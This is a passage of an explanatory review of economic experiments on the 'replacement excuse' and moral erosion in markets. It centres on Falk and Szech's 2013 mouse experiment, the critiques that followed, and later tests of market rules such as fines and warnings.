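# Experimental evidence on the replacement excuse and moral erosion in markets

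## The question before 2013 and the concepts needed to test it

The replacement excuse is the argument "if I don't do it, someone else will", which people use to justify an act that pays them and harms someone else. In economists' experiments on it, participants can earn money by causing a real loss to a third party. Some participants make that choice alone, others in a market, a group or a contest. Economists want to know whether trading and competing make people more willing to cause the loss and, if so, whether the reason is their belief that others would cause it anyway.

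An airline considering dropping a route for the sake of the climate can argue that a competitor will add a flight in its place, and a passenger considering staying at home can argue that somebody else will take the cheap seat. *Morals in multi-unit markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2020) opens with this example and points to anecdotal evidence of the same reasoning in the opioid market, shipping and the weapons trade. The emissions are an externality, a cost that a decision or trade imposes on someone who takes no part in it. If the airline's argument is sound, dropping the route loses it money without reducing emissions, but if the argument is unsound, flying the route does damage that the airline could have prevented.

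### Does commerce civilise or corrupt?

People suspected that markets change morals long before anyone ran experiments on it. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) list contributions to the debate from Montesquieu in 1748 through Adam Smith and Marx to the present. Some thinkers argue that people who must trade with each other repeatedly have to behave decently to keep their partners. Others argue that markets make dealings anonymous and reward private advantage until communal habits decline, a view readers usually associate with Marx. Smith is hard to place in either camp because he too worried about what commercial incentives do to people.

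The economist Andrei Shleifer shifted the argument from character to costs in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004), which examines five practices that critics tend to blame on greed: child labour, corruption, very high executive pay, manipulated earnings reports and the commercial ventures of universities. Child labour shows the mechanism most plainly. Children cost a factory less than adults, so a firm that hires them can cut its prices. Prices then fall across the market, which reduces the income of a competing owner who has refused to hire children. Shleifer assumes that this owner treats ethical conduct as a normal good, buying less of it when he is poorer. He therefore gives way because refusing has become too expensive, or he holds out and may go under. He still cares about children as much as before, and he need not believe that his refusal is futile, which distinguishes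 Shleifer's mechanism from the replacement excuse.

Shleifer is nevertheless optimistic about the long run. He doubts that consumers and investors will punish bad conduct quickly enough to save ethical firms, and he thinks that moral appeals work mainly on firms with profits to spare. But competition also makes societies richer, and richer societies pay for more ethical behaviour, through law as well as private choice. The paper offers examples and a mechanism but does not test its claims about the short or long run. Theorists have since disputed its pessimism about the short run. In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2022) present a model in which intense competition does not crowd out the ethics of suppliers who judge acts by their consequences, though it may lower the standards of highly ethical suppliers and non-profits.

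### What a market can hide

Charles Plott studied externalities in the laboratory two decades before Shleifer wrote. Textbook theory held that a market with an externality behaves as if the externality did not exist. Policy makers found this hard to believe, because people are aware of others and care about them. In *Externalities and Corrective Policies in Experimental Markets* (1983), Plott put six buyers and six sellers in a room. Each seller had a list of costs, and each buyer had a list of the sums Plott would pay for the units they bought. Traders kept the difference between the listed figure and the price, plus a commission of five cents per trade. They traded in a double auction, a market in which buyers and sellers post offers continuously and either side can accept. Each participant also had a damage schedule showing how much they would lose as the total number of trades rose.

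Supply and demand alone predicted 24 trades per period at a price of $2.44, but the group as a whole would have earned most with 13. Plott ran two sessions without any corrective policy. In the last two periods of each session, participants made 24 trades three times and 26 once, at average prices within about two cents of the prediction. Near that volume, one more trade earned the two traders five cents each in commission but cost every participant about four cents, so the ten others lost about 40 cents in total. When Plott taxed each unit, or issued only 13 tradable licences, volume settled at or close to 13.

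Plott concluded that the participants knew how their trades affected others but that this knowledge did not perceptibly change their behavior. The experiment provides impressive evidence on prices and quantities but little on conscience, because the victims were fellow traders who were each doing the same damage in return. No participant ever faced the choice alone, so the data contain no individual baseline. Participants could also trade several units each, so a seller who held back might only leave room for another seller.

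In 2007, the economist Joel Sobel argued that one trader's refusal to trade in a large competitive market leaves the outcome unchanged. Ziegler and colleagues cite him for what they call the replacement logic, in which traders realise that their own actions do not change the overall outcome and feel justified in taking the profit. In such a market, the offers of many buyers and sellers together set a price. If a buyer who values the item above that price refuses to buy, another buyer takes her place at practically the same price. The seller still sells and the harm still follows, so her refusal changes only who gets the gain. Even a buyer who cares a good deal about other people will then trade, as long as she would rather trade herself than let someone else do so at that price.

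Prices and volumes alone are a poor guide to traders' morals, because a market of caring people and a market of indifferent ones can produce the same figures. Plott's 24 trades are consistent with both. The economist Axel Ockenfels gives a simpler case in Scientific American's *Is Greed Good?*. He and his colleague Bolton let nine buyers bid for certificates worth $20. The price went above $19, although people in a one-to-one version had split the money about equally. A bidder who wants to split the gain equally with the seller can't do so, because a bid of $10 loses to a higher one. Ockenfels interprets this to mean that the rules of a market make everyone act selfishly, whether or not they are selfish.

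Sobel's conclusion depends on someone else being able to step in. Economists call a person pivotal if their choice decides whether the harm occurs. In a single-unit market, where each trader can trade at most one item, a refusal often reduces the total number of trades because the remaining traders have no capacity to make up for it. In a multi-unit market, each trader can trade several items, and if each can trade enough of them, nobody is pivotal.

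### A rule for keeping the explanations apart

A small formula helps here. It is this report's own simplification, and none of the studies uses it in this form. A person does the harmful act if

m > a(1 − r)H + D

The gain is m, the harm is H, and a is the person's concern for the harm, expressed in money. The letter r stands for the chance that someone else will do the act if this person refuses, so 1 − r is the chance of being pivotal. D is the person's aversion to doing the act themselves, whatever would have happened otherwise. It may come from guilt, shame, or a conviction that one should not be the person who does such things. The whole right-hand side is the reservation price, the smallest payment for which the person will accept the harm.

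Suppose the act pays 10 and the person counts the harm as a loss of 25, so m = 10 and aH = 25. With D = 0 and no chance of replacement (r = 0), the right-hand side is 25 and the person refuses. If r rises to 0.8, the expected harm falls to 0.2 × 25 = 5 and the person acts. With D = 8 and r still at 0.8, the right-hand side is 5 + 8 = 13 and the person refuses. At that D, the person acts only if r exceeds 0.92. A person whose D exceeds 10 refuses even when replacement is certain.

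An experimenter observes only the choice, or at best the reservation price. Say that participants with D = 8 demand 33 when they decide alone, and that similar participants demand 25 in a market. Researchers call such a gap moral erosion: a greater readiness to accept harm to third parties in one setting than the same kind of people show when deciding alone. But at least three different changes produce exactly this gap:

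| What changed | In the rule | Reservation price |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (deciding alone) | aH = 25, r = 0, D = 8 | 33 |
| Weaker concern for the victim | aH falls to 17 | 25 |
| Correct reasoning about consequences | r rises to 0.32 | 25 |
| An excuse that removes the guilt | D falls to 0 | 25 |

These three groups of people deserve different verdicts. People whose concern has weakened have changed what they value. People who respond to a higher r may care as much as ever, and if only consequences matter, they are right to respond as long as their estimate of r is accurate. But they may deceive themselves about r, since anyone who wants the money has a motive to overestimate it. People whose D has dropped have found a way to feel better about an act whose consequences haven't changed.

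The rule does not account for the chance that a refusal may persuade others to refuse or move the price a little, or that the replacement may be more careful or more reckless than the person who stepped aside. And because *a* is measured in money, Shleifer's factory owner has a lower *a* once he is impoverished, even though he minds child labour as much as before.

To separate the explanations, researchers need several treatments, which are versions of an experiment given to different participants. One treatment can raise r while the payments and the harm stay fixed. Researchers can also ask participants what they expect others to do, which measures the r they believe in. This may differ from the true r. To test whether participants' concern has weakened lastingly, researchers can have them do a task alone before and after the market.

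### Making the harm real and measuring the norm

People can express concern for an imaginary victim without giving anything up, so researchers attach real losses to the choices. Ziegler and colleagues set aside donations to UNICEF for measles vaccines, worth about €1.50 each, and cancelled one for every trade. They measured reservation prices outside the market with a price list. On each row, a participant chooses between the donation and a sum of money, which rises in 21 steps from nothing to twice the donation's value. Someone who keeps the donation at €1 and takes the money at €2 has a reservation price between those amounts. Some participants never switch to the money, and the researchers record their reservation price as the highest amount on the list, which understates how much they care.

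Bartling and colleagues used a larger stake, asking participants to choose between up to 20 Swiss francs for themselves and a 60-franc donation that pays for a leprosy patient's surgery in India. They point out that markets reveal reservation prices only loosely, because a participant who accepts 10 francs might have accepted 4. In the 2013 mouse experiment, the stake was the life of a laboratory mouse that would otherwise be killed. In all of these designs, participants who take the money fail to prevent harm rather than cause it, which may trouble them less. This matters little when comparing two treatments with the same stake, but it matters more for claims about how callous people are in general.

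Measuring social norms requires a different method. A norm can be prescriptive, a shared view of what is appropriate, or descriptive, a belief about what most people do. Asking people directly for their moral opinions invites answers that make them look good. Krupka and Weber's *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013) addresses this problem by paying respondents to match each other's ratings. The experimenter describes a choice and asks each respondent to rate how socially appropriate it is. Respondents earn money only if their rating matches the one that other respondents give most often, so they have a reason to report what they think everyone recognises as the norm rather than their own opinion.

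Bartling and colleagues used the method to ask about taking 20 francs when that meant the surgery would not happen. Respondents rated the choice on a five-point scale and earned 10 francs for matching the most common answer. Of 62 respondents, 61 rated the choice as inappropriate and 32 picked the harshest rating. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, tested whether people bend their ratings to suit their own position. They used the dictator game, in which one participant decides how to divide money and the other has no say. Those who divided, those who received and disinterested observers gave much the same ratings.

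Measuring the norm separately from behaviour also lets researchers study norm compliance, the extent to which people do what they themselves recognise as the norm. They can then distinguish traders who come to think the harm acceptable from those who think it wrong and cause it anyway. Ziegler and colleagues argue that the case for government intervention is stronger where traders condemn their own conduct.

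### Moral wiggle room

The best evidence before 2013 that people look for ways to lower D came from the dictator game. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, suspected that much of the generosity in such games comes from reluctance to appear unfair, to others or to oneself. In their basic version, a dictator chose either $6 for himself and $1 for the other person, or $5 for each. Most chose the equal division, according to *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006), a Marginal Revolution blog post on the study. The researchers then let dictators leave the link between their choice and its result uncertain, and found that dictators behaved significantly less generously.

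In one variation, dictators could click a button to learn how their choice affected the other person, or choose not to find out. The information was free, so anyone who cared about the other person's payoff had reason to get it. Participants chose to stay ignorant, and fair behaviour declined. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) repeated this test under double-blind conditions, so that nobody could connect a choice with a person, and confirmed the result. Fear of the experimenter's disapproval is therefore an unlikely explanation.

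Another variation comes closer to the replacement excuse. Two dictators chose at the same time, and the unequal division took effect only if both picked it. Each was much more likely to choose selfishly than a dictator deciding alone. Sharing the decision seems to have lowered D, the discomfort of being the one responsible. Weighing the dictator's own gain against the harm would not explain the change, because a selfish choice earns nothing and does no harm if the partner chooses fairly. The chance of being pivotal shrinks both in the same proportion, so a dictator who weighs only those two should choose exactly as he would alone. A more innocent motive is also possible, since a selfish choice can earn the partner an extra dollar and a dictator may care about that.

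## The 2013 mouse experiment

In *Morals and Markets*, the economists Falk and Szech (2013) had participants choose between money and the life of a mouse, either alone or as traders in a working market, and compared how many took the money. The harm was much more serious than in Dana, Weber and Kuang's study, where dictators became more selfish when they shared a decision, but did not trade, and their victims lost only a few dollars. Bartling and colleagues dispute Falk and Szech's conclusion but call the paper seminal and highly influential.

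Falk and Szech ran the experiment in Bonn in May 2012 with 787 participants. They assigned them to treatments at random, so differences in behaviour between treatments should come from the treatments themselves rather than from who was in them.

### The mouse and the choice

Laboratories had bred the mice for animal experiments and then found them unsuitable, for instance because a gene manipulation had failed. The mice were healthy, but laboratories commonly kill such "surplus" animals because keeping them costs money. Falk and Szech bought every mouse that a participant saved and housed it with a few others. A saved mouse had a life expectancy of about two years.

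Before choosing, participants saw a picture of a mouse and read that its life was "entrusted to your care". They also knew how long it could expect to live if they saved it. The instructions, which Econlib's *Of Mice and Men* (2013) quotes in translation, described "a healthy, young mouse" that lived with some others. A short video then showed how laboratories gas mice. Participants learned only in a debriefing at the end that the mice were surplus animals that the laboratory would otherwise have killed.

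Falk and Szech argue that this information did not affect the consequences, because each mouse lived or died as the instructions said. They concede that it might have changed how participants saw the choice. Participants who took the money were declining to rescue a mouse, but they had good reason at the time to think they were causing its death.

In the individual treatment, 124 people chose once between option A, in which the mouse survived and they earned nothing, and option B, in which the mouse died and they earned 10 euros. Bartling and colleagues count 57 people who chose option B, or 46.0 percent (45.9 in the original paper).

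### Trading over a life

For the bilateral market, Falk and Szech paired 36 sellers, each with a mouse, with 36 buyers. If a pair agreed on a price, the seller received that price, the buyer received the rest of 20 euros, and the mouse died. If they did not agree, both earned nothing and the mouse lived. They bargained in a double auction and could make as many offers as they liked. Falk and Szech stressed in the instructions that nobody had to make or accept an offer.

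The multilateral market used the same rules with more traders. Falk and Szech ran six sessions, each with seven buyers and nine sellers, and every seller had one mouse. The screen showed all open offers. At most seven of the nine sellers could trade in each period.

Both markets ran for ten periods. *Of Morals, Markets and Mice* (Breyer and Weimann, 2014) points out that only one randomly drawn period counted for payment.

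A trading price can be well above the seller's reservation price, so Falk and Szech used the lowest price at which each seller traded over the ten periods. They counted a seller as willing if that price was 10 euros or less. By this measure, 26 of 36 sellers (72.2 percent) were willing in the bilateral market and 41 of 54 (75.9 percent) in the multilateral market. Both shares differ from the share in the individual treatment at the 1 percent significance level.

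| Treatment | People whose choices count | Willing to accept 10 euros or less |
|---|---|---|
| Individual choice | 124 | 46.0% |
| Individual price list | 96 | 42.7% |
| Individual choice with a passive beneficiary | 58 | 44.8% |
| Individual purchase of a lottery ticket | 43 | 46.5% (ticket worth 10.50 euros on average) |
| Bilateral market | 36 sellers | 72.2% |
| Multilateral market | 54 sellers | 75.9% |

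The shares in the four individual treatments lie within four percentage points of one another, and the shares in both markets are far higher. But each seller had ten opportunities to give in, while a person in the individual treatment had only one. Bartling and colleagues later centred their criticism on this difference. Falk and Szech recalculated the shares using each seller's median trading price, in case some had accepted a low price by mistake. The results were 67 percent for the bilateral market and 76 percent for the multilateral one, both still significantly above the individual treatment. The median covers only concluded trades, so it does not correct for the sellers' extra opportunities.

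### What it takes to persuade someone alone

A single offer of 10 euros does not show how strongly people object. Falk and Szech therefore gave another 96 participants a price list with 20 rows, in which the payment for the mouse's death rose from 2.50 to 50 euros. The experimenters then drew one row at random and carried out the participant's choice for that row.

At 5 euros, 34.4 percent accepted, and at 10 euros, 42.7 percent did. Acceptance reached 71.9 percent, about the share of willing sellers in the bilateral market, only at 47.50 euros. Matching the multilateral market's 75.9 percent would have taken more than 50 euros. Between 24 and 27 of the 96 participants, roughly a quarter, must therefore have refused even the highest payment on the list.

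The market need not have lowered any one person's price for a mouse's life by as much as the gap between 47.50 and 10 euros suggests. Most people given the price list either accepted a small sum or held out for a large one, and only 28 of the 96 switched between 10 and 47.50 euros. With so few people in such a wide range, even a moderate rise in the share of willing people corresponds to a large difference in price.

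Falk and Szech also used the price-list responses to simulate how often pairs in the bilateral market would trade if they valued the mice as the price-list participants did. Trades should be rarer than individual acceptance because both people must be willing. The simulation predicted trades in 25.9 percent of cases, but the actual figure was 47.7 percent. This comparison supports their interpretation better than the headline shares do because it does not depend on each seller's lowest price, though repetition could still have changed what traders were willing to accept.

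In the markets, too, some sellers never sold for 10 euros or less, including 13 of the 54 in the multilateral market and 10 of the 36 in the bilateral market. Only one trade in the multilateral market had a higher price (10.10 euros), so at least 12 of the 13 never sold at all. Some of them may have been willing to sell but found no buyer, since two sellers in every period had to go without one. In the bilateral market, some of the 10 may have sold for more than 10 euros.

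The number of trades stayed constant over the ten periods in both markets, so Falk and Szech think some participants may never have been tempted. They speculate that these people followed a rule like Kant's that some things have a dignity and therefore no price. In the earlier decision rule, such a person has a D so large that neither money nor the certainty of replacement would change their mind.

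### Falling prices

Buyers and sellers in the bilateral market mostly split the money equally. The median price was 10 euros, and 80.7 percent of trades were at prices between 9 and 11 euros. In the multilateral market the average price was only 5.1 euros, so a typical buyer earned about three times as much as the seller. The average there fell from 6.4 euros in the first period to 4.5 in the last. Falk and Szech see this decline as a further sign of moral decay, and suggest that low prices may have made it seem acceptable to offer or accept them.

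The low price level by itself is weak evidence that trading reduced concern for the mice. If the traders had valued the mice exactly as the price-list participants did, 42.7 percent of the nine sellers, or 3.8 on average, would have been willing to sell at 10 euros. The same percentage of the seven buyers, or 3.0 on average, would have been willing to buy. Sellers would then have undercut one another, and the price would have dropped below 10 euros without any change in anyone's concern for mice.

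The number of trades is harder to explain this way. Almost every price was 10 euros or less, so if valuations had not changed, an average of at most 3.8 sellers per period would have been willing to trade. Falk and Szech's price analysis covers 297 trades over 60 periods, or about five per period. Even counting period by period, more people sold than expected from the price list.

### Ruling out simpler explanations

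A trade in either market generated 20 euros, while a death in the individual treatment generated 10. Sellers might therefore have agreed to trade partly out of kindness to the buyer. To check this, Falk and Szech repeated the individual choice with 58 pairs, in which one person decided and a passive partner also received 10 euros if the mouse died. Of the deciders, 44.8 percent took the money, almost the same share as in the individual treatment. A wish to benefit someone else does not seem to explain why a larger share accepted a mouse's death in the markets.

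Traders might also have seen the death as a side effect of a purchase, whereas people choosing alone saw it as their way of earning money. To test this, Falk and Szech offered 43 participants a lottery ticket for 2 euros that paid 10 or 15 euros with equal probability, an average gain of 10.50 euros after the ticket's cost. Buying the ticket meant that a mouse died, and 46.5 percent bought it. Turning the choice into a purchase made no visible difference, though a group of 43 is too small to rule out a modest one.

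Double auctions might also lower the prices people accept for anything, with or without a victim. Falk and Szech therefore ran the price list and the multilateral market again with a coupon for the University of Bonn's merchandise shop, whose sale harmed nobody else. They compared reservation prices in the market and on the price list, using regressions that allow for partly observed values, such as that of a participant who refuses every payment on the list. The market lowered the prices people would accept for a mouse by a large and statistically significant amount. The effect for coupons was much smaller and not significant, and the difference between the two effects was significant. Coupon prices also showed no significant trend over the ten periods.

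This comparison is the best evidence in the paper that something about the harm matters, since the coupon traders faced the same auction and the same ten periods. It is weaker evidence about what that something is, because more than one explanation fits. Szech says in the University of Bonn's press release, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), that people selling a morally neutral good have no guilt to share and no behaviour to excuse. The same pattern would also appear if bargaining distracted mouse traders from the victim, because coupon traders had no victim to forget.

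### Four mechanisms and one design

Falk and Szech expected markets to lower moral standards for several reasons. A trade needs two people's consent, so each can feel that the guilt is only partly theirs. People learn what others consider acceptable by watching them trade, and they may take the existence of a market as a sign that trading is allowed. Bargaining and competition also draw attention to money and away from the victim. All of these effects can occur between one buyer and one seller.

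The replacement excuse is available only in the multilateral market, where a seller can argue that if he keeps his mouse, the buyer will trade with another seller and another mouse will die. Falk and Szech call this the diffusion of being pivotal. It corresponds to a higher r in the decision rule. Shared guilt lowers D, and distraction lowers the weight a person gives to the harm. Seeing others trade could lower either one.

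In the bilateral market, the mouse lived if either trader refused, so both were fully pivotal and r was zero. The replacement excuse therefore cannot explain the rise from 46.0 to 72.2 percent, unless traders misunderstood very simple rules. Most of the gap between individuals and markets was already present in this setting, where no one could be replaced. The other three mechanisms all became possible at once when participants moved from choosing alone to bargaining, so the design cannot show how much each contributed to the increase. The passive-partner treatment comes closest to separating them, but the partner had no say in the decision and so could not share responsibility for it.

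Isolating the replacement excuse requires comparing the two markets. Falk and Szech predicted that more sellers would be willing in the multilateral market, because each would feel less pivotal. The difference was 3.7 percentage points and not statistically significant, but this does not rule out an effect. With 36 and 54 sellers, the 95 percent margin of error is about 19 points in either direction, and the true margin is probably wider because sellers in the same session influenced one another. The 75.9 percent is also a lower bound on the share of willing sellers, since some may have failed to find a buyer.

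About the same share of sellers agreed to the killing in the larger market as in the bilateral one, for roughly half the money. The chance of being replaced could explain the lower prices, but the larger market also added competition between sellers and a screen full of other people's offers, and either of these could have pushed prices down. Sellers in the bilateral market might have accepted 5 euros too if a rival had forced them to.

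The multilateral market was also not particularly well suited to the replacement excuse. Two sellers had to go without a trade in every period, so another seller could often replace one who refused, but only if one of the sellers left over was willing to trade. A seller who refused also always saved the mouse in his care. Falk and Szech acknowledge that their replacement argument fails for a seller who cares specifically about his own mouse, and the instructions had encouraged that attachment. The paper reports no measure of how likely sellers thought it was that someone else would trade in their place.

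### What Falk and Szech claimed

Falk and Szech conclude, more cautiously, that market interaction "displays a tendency to lower moral values, relative to individually stated preferences" and, more broadly, that "for a given population, markets erode moral values". Both statements rely on the definition in the account of the price list, where the moral value of the mouse is the smallest sum for which a person will let it die. Erosion therefore means a fall in this reservation price. The claim does not require that anyone cares less about mice, and Falk and Szech write that replaceable sellers may find moral values harder to sustain "even if values per se remain unchanged".

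The experiment cannot test whether markets make people worse, which is what most readers would take "erode moral values" to mean. Falk and Szech compared different people in different treatments and did not have traders choose alone after the market closed. A seller who traded a mouse for 5 euros might have refused the same sum in private an hour later.

Falk and Szech think the true effect may be larger than the one they measured. To make the comparison fair, they also had to offer money to the people who chose alone, and other studies suggest that merely thinking about money makes people less helpful. Many people object to child labour and to the treatment of farm animals but still buy the cheapest clothes and meat, so Falk and Szech expect moral appeals to have limited power over harmful markets. They suggest the results may help explain why societies ban some markets altogether. They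 explicitly do not question market economies in general, and they add that moral outcomes are not usually valued more highly in command economies.

Critics objected to the general claim within months. Breyer and Weimann argued that the individual choice at a fixed price resembles a real market more closely than the bargaining does. Luetge and Rusch (2013), in a letter to Science titled *The Systematic Place of Morals in Markets*, denied that one comparison could support a verdict on markets as such. Falk and Szech replied that they had studied harm to third parties rather than how trade benefits the traders. They added that shared guilt and the "replacement logic" may matter in many settings outside markets, including groups that decide together. They said they had already found less moral behaviour in groups, in work with the same mice.

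## First objections and markets that offer a harmless product, 2013 to 2019

Breyer and Weimann finished the first version of their critique in August 2013, three months after the mouse experiment appeared. They argued that Falk and Szech had misread their own data and that the data support the opposite conclusion. They set aside the usual complaint that laboratory results may not carry over to real life.

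### Which treatment was the market?

Consumers in most markets cannot influence the price. A supermarket shopper choosing between an ordinary chocolate bar and a fair-trade one, for example, simply decides whether the fair-trade bar is worth its higher price. Breyer and Weimann argue that participants in the individual treatment were in the same position, since they could give up 10 euros to save a mouse's life or keep the money. Participants given the price list could not influence the price either, because the experimenters drew it at random.

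Breyer and Weimann compare two people dividing 20 euros, by contrast, to wage negotiations or talks between governments. Each knows their own reservation price but not the other's, so each has a reason to bluff. Breyer and Weimann concede that double auctions can reproduce market outcomes, but note that these traders knew exactly how much money they had to divide, which real buyers and sellers rarely know. On their view, the true market is the treatment in which 45.9 percent accepted the mouse's death, and the treatment in which 72.2 percent did is bargaining outside the market, so moral norms count for more in markets.

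Falk and Szech (2015), in *Institutions and morals*, reply that economists have used the double auction to study markets in hundreds of experiments, and that its prices settle near the competitive level even with very few traders. Firms and customers arrive at the price of chocolate by trading, so a shopper can learn something from it about what other people accept. Participants could not learn this from the 10 euros, because the experimenters chose that amount.

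They also say that people with a price list set the price themselves and so cannot be price takers. This is a mistake, because participants chose the lowest price they would accept and a random draw set the actual price.

The dispute is partly about what counts as a market. Ziegler and colleagues follow a textbook definition in which buyers and sellers interact to set prices and exchange goods, so a person choosing alone is not in a market. Breyer and Weimann are still right that much everyday buying is a yes-or-no decision at a posted price, and the mouse experiment provides no evidence that buying this way makes people less moral.

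Their argument for reversing the conclusion is much weaker. It assumes that the double auction is not a market, although they accept that it can produce market outcomes. Since the individual treatment had no sellers, rivals or other customers, it cannot show how any of these affect a person's morals. Whichever treatment is called a market, people who bargained were more willing to accept the death than people who chose alone.

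### Counting dead mice

Breyer and Weimann prefer to judge an institution by its results, here the number of dead mice. In the individual treatment 45.9 percent of the mice died, and in the bilateral market 47.7 percent did, so the two hardly differ by that measure.

Falk and Szech object that this comparison leaves out the multilateral market, where traders made an average of 4.9 out of 7 possible trades. They calculate that 70 percent of the mice that could have died did die, significantly more than in the individual treatment. They divide by seven because there were only seven buyers, but each of the nine sellers had a mouse. Dividing by nine gives 54 percent, which is much closer to the individual figure.

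| Measure | Individual | Bilateral market | Multilateral market |
|---|---|---|---|
| People willing to accept 10 euros or less | 45.9% | 72.2% | 75.9% |
| Deaths as a share of possible deaths | 45.9% | 47.7% | 70% |
| Deaths as a share of all mice | 45.9% | 47.7% | 54% |

Falk and Szech also point out that a mouse in the bilateral market died only if two people agreed. If 45.9 percent of people are willing, the chance that two people picked at random are both willing is 0.459 × 0.459, or 21.1 percent. The actual figure, 47.7 percent, was more than twice as high.

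Breyer and Weimann call this calculation wrong, and they have a point. A seller who insists on 14 euros can still trade with a buyer who is content with 5, because the two amounts add up to less than 20. The correct method counts the pairs whose reservation prices add up to 20 euros or less. But the error seems small. Falk and Szech's more detailed simulation, based on the price list, predicted trades in 25.9 percent of cases, still far below the actual rate.

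The share of willing traders can also be estimated from the trading rate. If every pair split the 20 euros equally and traded whenever both were willing, a rate of 47.7 percent implies that about 69 percent of traders were willing, since 0.69 × 0.69 is roughly 0.477. This estimate does not use sellers' lowest prices, but it is close to the 72.2 percent that Falk and Szech obtained from those prices.

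Which measure is better depends on the question. A regulator who wants fewer mice to die should count deaths, and the share of mice killed was no higher in the bilateral market than among people choosing alone. But requiring two people to agree to each death can halve the number of deaths without making anyone less willing to kill. Studying how trading affects a person's conscience therefore requires measuring willingness, as Falk and Szech did.

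### Too many changes at once

Breyer and Weimann object that choosing alone and bargaining differed in at least three ways, whereas economists normally compare treatments that differ in only one. The experimenters fixed the price for people choosing alone, while traders negotiated theirs. Bargaining also involved at least two people, and groups are known to decide differently from individuals. And traders knew that any given period had only a one-in-ten chance of counting for payment. Breyer and Weimann also complain that nobody asked participants beforehand whether they thought killing mice was wrong.

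Falk and Szech reply that institutions can be compared even if they differ in many ways, just as you can find out whether a car or a bicycle gets you somewhere faster by trying both, although they differ in wheels, motor and much else. If participants are assigned to institutions at random, the difference in behaviour is an effect of the institution as a whole, whichever of its features produce it. Falk and Szech did not ask participants about mice beforehand because people like to appear consistent with what they have just said.

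Random assignment does control for participants' prior opinions. The objection about payment is also weak. Each row of the price list had only a one-in-twenty chance of counting, and 42.7 percent of participants accepted 10 euros there, about the same share as when the choice was certain to count, so low odds alone did not make people careless. Neither side examined what effect ten rounds of trading might have by themselves, which researchers began to study in 2020.

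Falk and Szech's analogy of a car and a bicycle supports only the claim that one package of rules made people more willing to accept the harm than the other did. It does not support a claim about markets in general, because a market with other rules could have different effects. Falk and Szech concede that changing several things at once makes it harder to discover why behaviour changed.

In their letter to Science, Luetge and Rusch argued that the slave trade and the sale of indulgences, which Falk and Szech had used as examples of immoral markets, were too extreme to represent markets as a whole. Markets can also punish bad conduct, for instance when sellers who refuse to serve certain groups earn less than their rivals. In their view, the moral effects of a real market depend mostly on the regulations around it.

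Falk and Szech replied that they had deliberately left out regulation "to allow for more general conclusions". But an unregulated market is itself a particular and rather unusual kind of market.

The letter also asked which alternative to markets would cause less moral erosion, and Falk and Szech had no answer. They compared markets with a person deciding alone, which is not a way to distribute goods among thousands of people. The realistic alternatives involve ministries, committees and firms, where people also share decisions. If Falk and Szech are right that people behave less morally in groups, these institutions may erode morals too.

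Econlib's commentary likewise attributed the result to people's readiness to share guilt, which requires other people but not a market. Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013), a post on an environmental law blog, objected to the word "erode" because it suggests lasting damage, which the experiment could not detect. Its author still found it plausible that bargaining weakens the check that moral intuitions normally provide, and saw a practical consequence for environmental policy, where governments increasingly rely on markets to limit pollution and protect species.

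Breyer and Weimann published their comment in 2015 under a new subtitle, *Be careful drawing policy conclusions from experimental findings!* That warning is easier to defend than the claim that the data support the opposite conclusion.

### Changing one rule at a time

If a bargaining market makes people more willing to do harm, better rules might reduce that willingness. Kirchler, Huber and colleagues tested several rules separately in *Market Design and Moral Behavior* (2015; final version 2016). Their 739 participants, students in Innsbruck, chose between money for themselves and a donation to UNICEF for measles vaccines.

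Some participants decided alone, making 22 choices between a payment for themselves, which rose from 0.40 to 21.40 euros, and a 10.70-euro donation to UNICEF. Others traded in a double auction with six sellers and four buyers. Each seller held a package of 100 vaccine doses, for which the experimenters would donate 21.40 euros to UNICEF. If a seller and a buyer agreed on a price, they split that money and UNICEF got nothing for the package. Both groups went through ten periods, one of which counted. Before the start, anyone with a moral objection could leave and keep the 10-euro attendance fee. Across all treatments, 34 people did, so the most strongly opposed may be missing from the results.

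Kirchler and colleagues then added one rule at a time to this basic version:

- A doctor who worked for Doctors Without Borders gave a ten-minute talk on measles and the vaccine.
- Participants could see, by seat number, who had taken money, and had to come to the front in that order to collect their pay.
- Observers could fine participants, at a cost to themselves. Each euro an observer spent took three euros from the person fined, up to nine euros per period.
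- In the auction only, a window appeared with every offer, warning that a trade would prevent a donation.

| Added rule | Deciding alone: payment at which people take the money | Double auction: share of possible trades concluded |
|---|---|---|
| None | about €9.40 on average | 82–84% |
| Doctor's talk | about €0.90 higher, not significant | 82–84% |
| Visible choices | about €1.80 higher | 82–84% |
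| Risk of a fine | about €2.10 higher | 69% |
| Warning with every offer | not tested | 82–84% |

Only the risk of a fine improved behaviour in both settings, and it did so from the first period, before anyone had paid a fine. Observers were lenient, and people who traded in the auction lost an average of 1.61 euros, a small part of what they could gain. But nobody knew that at the start, and the maximum fine of nine euros exceeded the average price of about 7.40 euros that sellers received in the basic auction. In the decision rule, a fine reduces the gain m but does not change the person's concern for the victim, so participants may have harmed fewer children because they feared for their profits.

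The warning window provides some evidence on Falk and Szech's idea that bargaining distracts traders from the victim. If distraction were the main problem, a reminder with every offer should have reduced trade, but it had no measurable effect. This evidence is weak because each version had only eight markets. The margin of error is about 17 percentage points in either direction, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

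Making choices visible raised the price at which people who decided alone would take the money, but had no measurable effect in the auction. Kirchler and colleagues suggest that someone deciding alone has nobody else to blame, while each trader can say that the deal needed the other's consent. Traders also constantly watch others trade and may conclude that trading is acceptable. Under either explanation, the presence of other traders lowers D, the discomfort of doing the act oneself. Kirchler and colleagues offer this only as a conjecture, and they decline to compare the two settings statistically because the settings differ in so many ways.

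People in the auctions rated those who traded as less moral than those who refused, with averages of 3.05 and 4.62 on a scale from 0 (very immoral) to 6 (very moral). Ignorance of the moral issue therefore can't explain why traders in most versions completed more than eight in ten possible trades.

Kirchler and colleagues partly agree with Breyer and Weimann about what counts as a market. They think choosing from a list resembles the everyday decisions of consumers, who accept or refuse a price but cannot bargain over it.

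### A clean product on the same shelf

A participant who wanted to spare a mouse or pay for a vaccine had to give up the trade and all the money from it. A chocolate buyer has an easier choice, because she can pay a little more for a fair-trade bar and still eat chocolate.

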